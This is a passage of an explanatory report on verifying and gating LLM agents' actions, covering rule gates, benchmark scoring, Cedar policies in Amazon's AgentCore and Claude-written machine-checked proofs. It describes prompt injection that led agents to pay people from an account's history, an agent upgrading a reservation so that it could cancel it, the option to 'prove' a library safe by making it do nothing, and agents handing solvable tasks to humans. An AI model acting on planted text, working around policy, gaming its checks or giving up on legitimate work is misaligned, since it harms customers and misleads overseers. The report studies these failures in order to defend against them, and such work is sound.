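A better scorer would check the outcome as well as whether the agent followed the rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) uses a list of the correct changes for each airline task and counts a session as wrongful if the agent makes any other change. This can catch harm that no rule mentions, but it may also penalise an acceptable solution that isn't on the list.

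Counting only the attacker's intended outcome can also miss harm. Yu and colleagues planted malicious instructions in a simulated bank account, and their gate blocked every payment to the attacker. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent responded to the planted text by paying somebody in the account's history. The rules allowed these payments because the recipients were known, and the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks. With another model, Llama-3.3-70B, the agent made such payments in 11 of 140 runs, totalling $41,250.

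Researchers can also test the scorer before they use it. *MANTRA* (2026) translates both the scoring checks and a world model into SMT formulas. Z3 looks for a sequence of actions that passes the checks but is impossible or forbidden in the world model. Each sequence it finds reveals a mistake in either the checks or the world model, though a misunderstanding that affects both can go undetected.

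The score should cover safety and usefulness together. Yu and colleagues report the share of sessions in which the agent completed the task without a violation. The gate raised this share from 32.4% to 47.6% for the airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% for the shop, but most of the shop's gain disappears if a customer's single "yes" may cover several changes.

Even this measure can reward inaction. With Llama as the airline agent, the gate raised safe completion from 18.4% to 46.8% of 250 sessions. The agent made only 28 changes in those sessions, so at least 89 of its 117 successes involved no change. Evidently, many airline tasks are best handled by leaving the records alone. A trial should therefore include an agent that never changes anything, to show how much of the score requires useful work.

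If an independent scorer finds no violations in 300 representative tasks, one can be about 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 1%. No number of tasks would support that conclusion if the scorer only repeats the gate's rules. The experiments should also include agents that know the rules and look for harmful actions that satisfy them, since ordinary tasks may never expose these gaps in the rules.

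### False rejections

The shop policy's instruction to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation initially became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have succeeded. Yu and colleagues' automatic checks found this and other structural faults, which affected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the draft shop rules.

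Other false rejections come from misreading the policy. The airline doesn't let passengers with basic economy tickets change their flights, but it lets them upgrade their cabin. The gate blocked both. The separate scoring rules contained the same mistake, so they counted all 228 of the gate's airline refusals as correct in a replay of recorded sessions. Yu and colleagues found the mistake only when they had another AI model review a sample of refusals and compared its objections with the records. At least four refusals in the sample were wrong.

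Rules that block attacks can also block legitimate work. In a test with a simulated workplace chat system, Yu and colleagues tightened a rule so that agents could act only on recipients and other targets that the user had named. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 runs to none, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, because legitimate work often depends on information the agent finds along the way. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, for example, the account number may appear only in the bill, and the rule blocks it just as it would block a number that an attacker had planted there.

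### Time per action

Checking against rules like these takes very little time. The SMT check by Wu and colleagues took 0.44 milliseconds on average, and the gate by Yu and colleagues took about 3 microseconds per decision. Yu and colleagues also tried a language model as the judge in place of the gate. The average session took 37.1 seconds with the model and 21.3 seconds with the gate, and the difference in completed tasks between the two was not statistically significant.

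Planning in advance raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from 32 to 80 cents. SOTERIA's median planning time was between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds per conversation turn, depending on the model, and the slowest 1% of turns took more than about 5 to 8 seconds. The monitor added almost no overhead, and sessions often finished sooner with it because the agent wasted less time on mistakes.

None of these times includes an agent's own search for a proof, which a contract like the Airlock's would require.

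### Agents that give up or find another way

A blocked agent may give up on its task. In the data theft scenario, Wu and colleagues' agent eventually acknowledged that it couldn't reach its goal, which was the right outcome for an attack. The same response to a false rejection would leave a legitimate task unfinished.

Agents also give up when nothing has blocked them. Without guardrails, Opus 4.6 made the necessary change in only 57% of the shop tasks that required one. It transferred 23 tasks to a human, including one in which it had already found the customer, the order and the product. With SOTERIA's plan, which specified what to change and when, Opus 4.6 always made the necessary type of change. A verified plan can make an agent more likely to act, though this may be due to the plan's guidance rather than its verification.

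If an agent can't finish, an explicit refusal is more useful than an endless search. In a pilot of 47 runs, *VReAct* (2026) compared agents with and without verification on ten questions. The unverified agents answered none and always ran until they reached a limit on steps or text. The best verified agent answered eight and declined the other two. The pilot tested how runs end, so it doesn't establish how accurate such agents would be on other tasks.

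Finding another way to complete a task can be worse than giving up. In one airline task, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. This is a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, according to He and colleagues. The benchmark gave the agent full marks, so its designers may have read the policy differently.

SOTERIA would have blocked this cancellation because the agent hadn't checked whether the passenger had already flown. But its two formal cancellation rules don't cover how a reservation came to be in business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and made the missing check could satisfy both rules. If the airline objects to such upgrades, somebody has to notice this workaround and add a rule against it.

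## Formal checking in working systems

Amazon already uses formal rules to limit what its customers' agents may do, and Claude has written machine-checked proofs about widely used software. But each system establishes only something narrow, and Amazon's agent platform approves tool calls without checking any certificate.

### Cedar and permission to call a tool

Cedar is an open-source language that Amazon developed for writing rules about who may do what in a piece of software. In December 2025 Amazon introduced it in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The agent's tool calls go through a gateway, which runs a call only if the customer's Cedar policies allow it. With shortened names, two policies for the travel agent could be:

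```
permit (principal, action == Action::"book_room", resource)
when { context.price <= 900 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"book_room", resource)
when { context.rating < 7 };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" policy applies to it and no "forbid" policy does. The agent can book a room rated 8 for 900 euros, but not one rated 6. It can't use any other tools, because no policy permits their use.

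The gateway evaluates these conditions directly, so it needs neither a solver nor a certificate. The customer has to trust Cedar's evaluator, which is written in Rust. Disselkoen and colleagues (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024) wrote a simpler version in Lean and proved properties of it, for instance that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy. They have no such proof for the Rust program, so they run both programs on random policies and requests and compare the answers, a method called differential testing. Writing the proofs exposed 4 bugs in Cedar's validator, and random testing exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

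The validator matters because Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error. If a booking request left out the rating, the "forbid" policy above would cause an error, Cedar would ignore it, and the booking would go through. The validator compares each policy with a description of the data that requests contain. If the rating is optional, the validator rejects any policy that reads the rating without first checking that it is present.

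When somebody changes a policy, Cedar's analysis tool can translate the old and new versions into a formula that is satisfiable only if the new version allows some request that the old one denied. If the SMT solver cvc5 finds such a request, a person can inspect it. If cvc5 returns "unsatisfiable", the change grants no new permissions. Cedar's developers proved the translation correct in Lean, but the tool accepts the solver's answer without checking it, so a solver bug could hide a new permission.

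Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so the policy above would allow three bookings at 900 euros each, or 2,700 euros in total. The customer's software could include the running total in each request, but the decision would then depend on whether that software calculates the total correctly. The gateway also can't stop an agent that has another way to reach the same tool.

### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

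Amazon also sells a service that checks whether a chatbot's answer agrees with a written policy, such as a company's rules on leave. It uses the ARc system's method, in which language models translate the text into logic and an SMT solver checks the answer against the policy. Amazon made the service generally available in August 2025 and advertises "up to 99%" verification accuracy. The ARc results showed that a system can reach a figure like that and still fail to approve many correct answers.

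The service returns a finding, for example that the answer is valid, that it contradicts the policy, or that the text is too ambiguous to translate. It doesn't block the answer, so the customer's software has to decide what to do. It also reports any parts of the answer that it couldn't translate, which the finding doesn't cover.

Customers can see which rules a finding relied on, which helps them locate a mistake in the policy. But they don't receive a proof they could give to an independent checker, so they have to trust the solver as well as the translation. The service checks what a model writes, not what an agent does. If a chatbot correctly explains the refund policy and an agent then refunds the wrong customer, the explanation still passes.

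### Turning tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published a project in which a separate checker examines Claude's proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all of which were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software.

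To use OSS-Fuzz, a library's developers write a fuzz test, a short program that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The service runs the test on huge numbers of inputs and looks for crashes. Even so, it can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, since there are about 10⁴⁸ different inputs of just 20 bytes. If *F* is the fuzz test, Claude's task was to prove that

for every input *x* smaller than 64 megabytes, *F*(*x*) ends normally.

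Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project gets from a fuzz test to a checked proof:

1. A compiler combines the library and the fuzz test into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors. It adds instructions that make the program crash if it uses memory incorrectly, so that such errors can't pass unnoticed.
2. Software combines this program with formal descriptions of the processor and of Linux, and generates the statement to prove. Nobody writes any part of the statement by hand.
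3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it corrects the library. The software then generates a new statement for the corrected program, and Claude proves that one.

Some fuzz tests also contain assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. A test might compress some data, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original. Proving that this test never fails also proves that the library recovers the data every time the test runs.

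Step 4 lets the agent cheat, because the easiest way to prevent a library from crashing is to make it do nothing, and Rocq would accept the resulting proof. The project therefore penalises changes to the code, gives extra credit for a proof of which inputs a change affects, and keeps a log for people to audit. These measures are less certain than a kernel check, so readers can rely most on the proofs for libraries that needed no changes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these are the proofs Anthropic is publishing.

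### The size of the proofs and the bugs they exposed

Claude proved the property for 239 fuzz tests, some of which belong to the same library. The proofs contain about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The report gives a typical size of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines, but that would average more than 4 million per fuzz test, which doesn't fit the typical size of 600,000.

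Nobody has to read these lines, but relying on them requires trusting Rocq's kernel, which has had soundness bugs. There is no sign that any of Claude's proofs exploited such a bug, but outsiders can examine only some of the proofs. Lim and colleagues found public proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries.

EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, although it established far more than the absence of crashes. Lim and colleagues list the computation needed to generate proofs among the remaining problems. The 239 fuzz tests are only the successes, and Anthropic is also publishing the statements that Claude couldn't prove.

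Claude found and corrected hundreds of bugs along the way. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. These discoveries are useful even to someone who doubts the formal model, because a developer can confirm a bug by running the real library.

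The same is true of another example from autumn 2026, which Tolmach and Klaus discuss. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude write a formal model of the company's software kit for building agents, and this led to 16 corrections. Tolmach and Klaus call this good news but point out that it doesn't show whether the code is correct. A model with serious gaps can still reveal a bug, but it can't support a claim that no bugs remain.

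OpenNET also describes a proof about an interpreter for part of the Python language. The proof needed a formal description of how Python behaves, so the team tested the new interpreter against CPython, the standard one, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the remaining differences were known edge cases. As with Cedar, the proof relates a program to a formal description, and testing checks that description against the software people use.

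### What a fuzz test leaves out

Developers write fuzz tests to find crashes quickly, and a test usually makes one fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues show the problem with an invented library that reads data in pieces. A caller opens some data, asks for a number of bytes, perhaps asks for more, and closes it. If the data has length *c*, the reading position is *p* and the caller asks for *n* bytes, the library should copy

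min(*n*, *c* − *p*)

bytes, but because of a bug it copies min(*n*, *c*). The fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it. The position is then 0, so the two formulas agree and the proof succeeds. If another program reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data, only 24 remain for the second read. The library copies 40 anyway, and 16 of those come from memory that doesn't belong to the data.

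To estimate how much the fuzz tests omit, Lim and colleagues counted the functions that each library offers to other programs. In 29 of the 32 libraries with public proofs, the fuzz test used an average of 22.1% of those functions. The share was 58% for the compression library zlib and 0.7% for the web cache Varnish. Even a test that used every function might call them in only one order.

Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of test, which treats its input as a list of operations and can run any sequence the library's rules allow. It skips illegal operations, such as reading after closing, because a crash there would be the caller's fault. Their tests use 89.3% of the functions on average. Nobody has yet proved these tests safe, which would require invariants such as *p* ≤ *c* in the example, but running them has already exposed new bugs.

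The rules about legal calls are part of the specification, so they must be correct. AI agents extracted them from the code and documentation, and Lim and colleagues reviewed the results. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries for encrypted connections, because each has more than 2,000 functions and a test covering them would be too long to review properly.

### From the modelled computer to an ordinary one

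The proofs apply to programs that run a single thread (one sequence of instructions) and contain their own copies of all the code they use. Anthropic itself pointed out that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to shared code. A proof about the RISC-V version is still evidence about the x86 and ARM versions, since they come from the same source code. But a different compiler setting or system library can introduce an error that the proof doesn't rule out.

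*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder the usual environment is. Zellic and V12 produced a Lean proof about an x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before such a program reaches its own code, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library on RISC-V. The glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 and 4 in the simpler library.

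This proof assumes a specific processor and an operating system that never refuses a request for memory. It also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, before the program's own code runs. These are reasonable starting points for a project that began in September 2026, but anyone running the program on another machine would need to check the assumptions before relying on the theorem.

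Researchers have also extended agent-written proofs to the complete kernel of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that Claude Code helped write 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code. The work is unusual in also modelling the devices attached to the processor. People designed the overall plan and were heavily involved in the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

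The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of RISC-V that it used. That description plays the role of a world model, so trying to prove something with a world model can occasionally reveal a mistake in the model. This depends on the mistake making the proof harder, so an error that makes a proof easier would probably go unnoticed.

### lean-zip and the fault in Lean's runtime

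Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, and proved that for all data smaller than one gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This is a strong guarantee for someone storing an archive, because it means compression never loses data. But a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy the equation, so a user who wants smaller files still has to test whether the output is smaller. The equation also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, and an attacker would send one made by hand.

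kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the program with such files. A Claude agent received the code without the proofs or documentation, so that it wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and made more than 105 million attempts. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in places that the proofs didn't cover.

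One was in Lean's runtime. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. Computers store this sum in 64 bits, so it starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes can declare that its contents have a length of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, and the calculation becomes

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 23 (modulo 2⁶⁴).

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into that space. Lean's logic sets no limit on the size of whole numbers, and the proofs assumed that the runtime handled arrays correctly. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

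The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. This code reserved as much memory as the file specified, without comparing that figure with the file's actual size, and a false figure made the program crash. The agents hadn't proved anything about this part, so no theorem was wrong.

In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Leonardo de Moura explains that people need to trust only Lean's kernel to accept a result proved in Lean. That is true of lean-zip's theorem, but someone who runs lean-zip also has to trust the compiler, the runtime and the parts without proofs. The verified kernels con-leche and con-ron make the theorem more certain, but checking it with them wouldn't have revealed either bug.

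Testing can focus on the assumptions behind a proof. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for certificates about BPF programs and proves that the checker is sound. BPF programs are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, much like the packet filters in the early work on proof-carrying code. Keel's developers fed about 64 million altered certificates to Keel and to BCF, an unverified checker for the same purpose. For Keel, this tested whether the compiled program behaves as the proof assumes. Keel never crashed or misused memory, while the test exposed five numbered bugs in BCF's checker, two of which no other method had found.

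### What the successful cases share

Each case in the table concerns a narrow property that someone can state precisely. The cases differ in where the specification came from and what a user has to trust to accept the verdict.

| System | What a positive verdict means | Source of the specification | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar in AgentCore | A tool call satisfies the customer's policies. | The customer, sometimes with a model's help | Direct evaluation by a tested program |
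| Cedar's policy analysis | For example, a new policy allows nothing that the old one denied. | The two policies | A solver's verdict on a formula from a verified translation |
| Automated reasoning checks | The translated part of an answer follows from a policy. | A model's translation, with review by the customer | A solver's verdict |
| Anthropic and Theorem | A fuzz test never crashes in the modelled environment. | Existing fuzz tests | A proof that Rocq's kernel checked |
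| lean-zip | Decompression recovers the original data. | A standard requirement for compression | A proof that Lean's kernel checked |

Most of these specifications are also reusable. A company can apply one Cedar policy to every refund, and the RISC-V description was used for 239 programs. The work of writing and reviewing a specification is therefore spread over many uses, and each new use is another chance for someone to notice a mistake.

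In most cases, a specification existed or someone had reviewed it before the agent began writing proofs. Developers wrote the fuzz tests for their own purposes, so Claude couldn't choose an easy theorem. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes the verification of part of Binder, the component through which Android programs exchange messages. The team first asked the people responsible for Binder what would be worth proving. Binder's maintainer named two properties: no input from an ordinary program should crash the code, and the code should later clean up exactly the objects it had translated.

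A company can sometimes derive the specification from existing software. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and generates a statement that any correct Lean translation must satisfy, so nobody has to review a new specification for each file. Theorem argues that this approach will extend to complicated programs because many new features are variations on existing ones. However, the approach works only to the extent that people want the old behaviour.

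Without such a source, people spend much of their effort on specifications. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude wrote proofs about a cryptographic protocol, and most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. A full protocol can require people to audit a thousand lines of Lean. Succinct still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand.

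### Sending messages and buying goods

Some purchasing rules fit this pattern well. Many companies already had spending limits, lists of approved suppliers and rules about who may approve an order before they used agents. These rules apply to thousands of purchases, so a company can translate them once and review the translation carefully. Cedar can enforce them if the request contains the right facts.

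The choice of what to buy is much harder to specify. Suppose someone asks an agent for a replacement laptop charger under 40 euros. A policy can check the price and the seller, but a charger with the wrong plug would pass. If the manufacturer publishes a list of compatible chargers, the policy can require an item from that list. For a birthday present there is no such list, and the person may not know what they want until they see the options.

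Formal rules can likewise check only some properties of messages. A policy can restrict recipients, forbid attachments from a private folder or limit how many messages an agent sends in an hour. But an agent that can't attach a confidential document can still copy its contents into the message. Whether a message is tactful, accurate or sent at a bad moment depends on its meaning and the people involved. A person or another model would have to judge that, and the formal rule could only require their approval.

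Even the restriction on recipients may need a new exception for each task. If a user asks an agent to reply to everyone who signed up for an event, the right recipients depend on a list the agent hasn't read yet. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, a rule that limited agents to targets named by the user stopped the attacks but prevented most of the legitimate work.

Messages and payments are hard to take back, so a company might use formal rules for recipients and spending limits, and still have a person approve messages or purchases where a mistake would be serious.

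### Missing evidence from deployed agents

Amazon doesn't appear to have published how often Cedar blocks agents' calls in AgentCore, or how many of those blocks are mistakes. There also seem to be no public figures on harmful calls that customers' policies allowed. The bugs found during Cedar's development show how well its developers test the evaluator, but not whether customers write good policies.

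A company could collect some of this evidence without much risk. AgentCore has a mode that records what the policies would have decided without enforcing the decisions. Reviewers could examine separate samples of the calls the policies would have blocked and the calls they would have allowed. They would also need records from the tools, because the gateway can't log calls that bypass it.

Rare failures would take much more data to find. If one allowed call in 10,000 were harmful, a random sample of 300 allowed calls would contain no harmful ones about 97% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰). Reviewers would learn more by starting from complaints, refunds and security incidents, and checking whether the policy had allowed the calls involved.

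Agents that supply a proof for each action have an even shorter record, since the Airlock has no published results from use. A trial with real purchases would need to report completed tasks, time spent on proofs, and how often people changed the contract after it blocked an action. Frequent changes could mean that the original contract was too strict, or that people were loosening it to get their work done.
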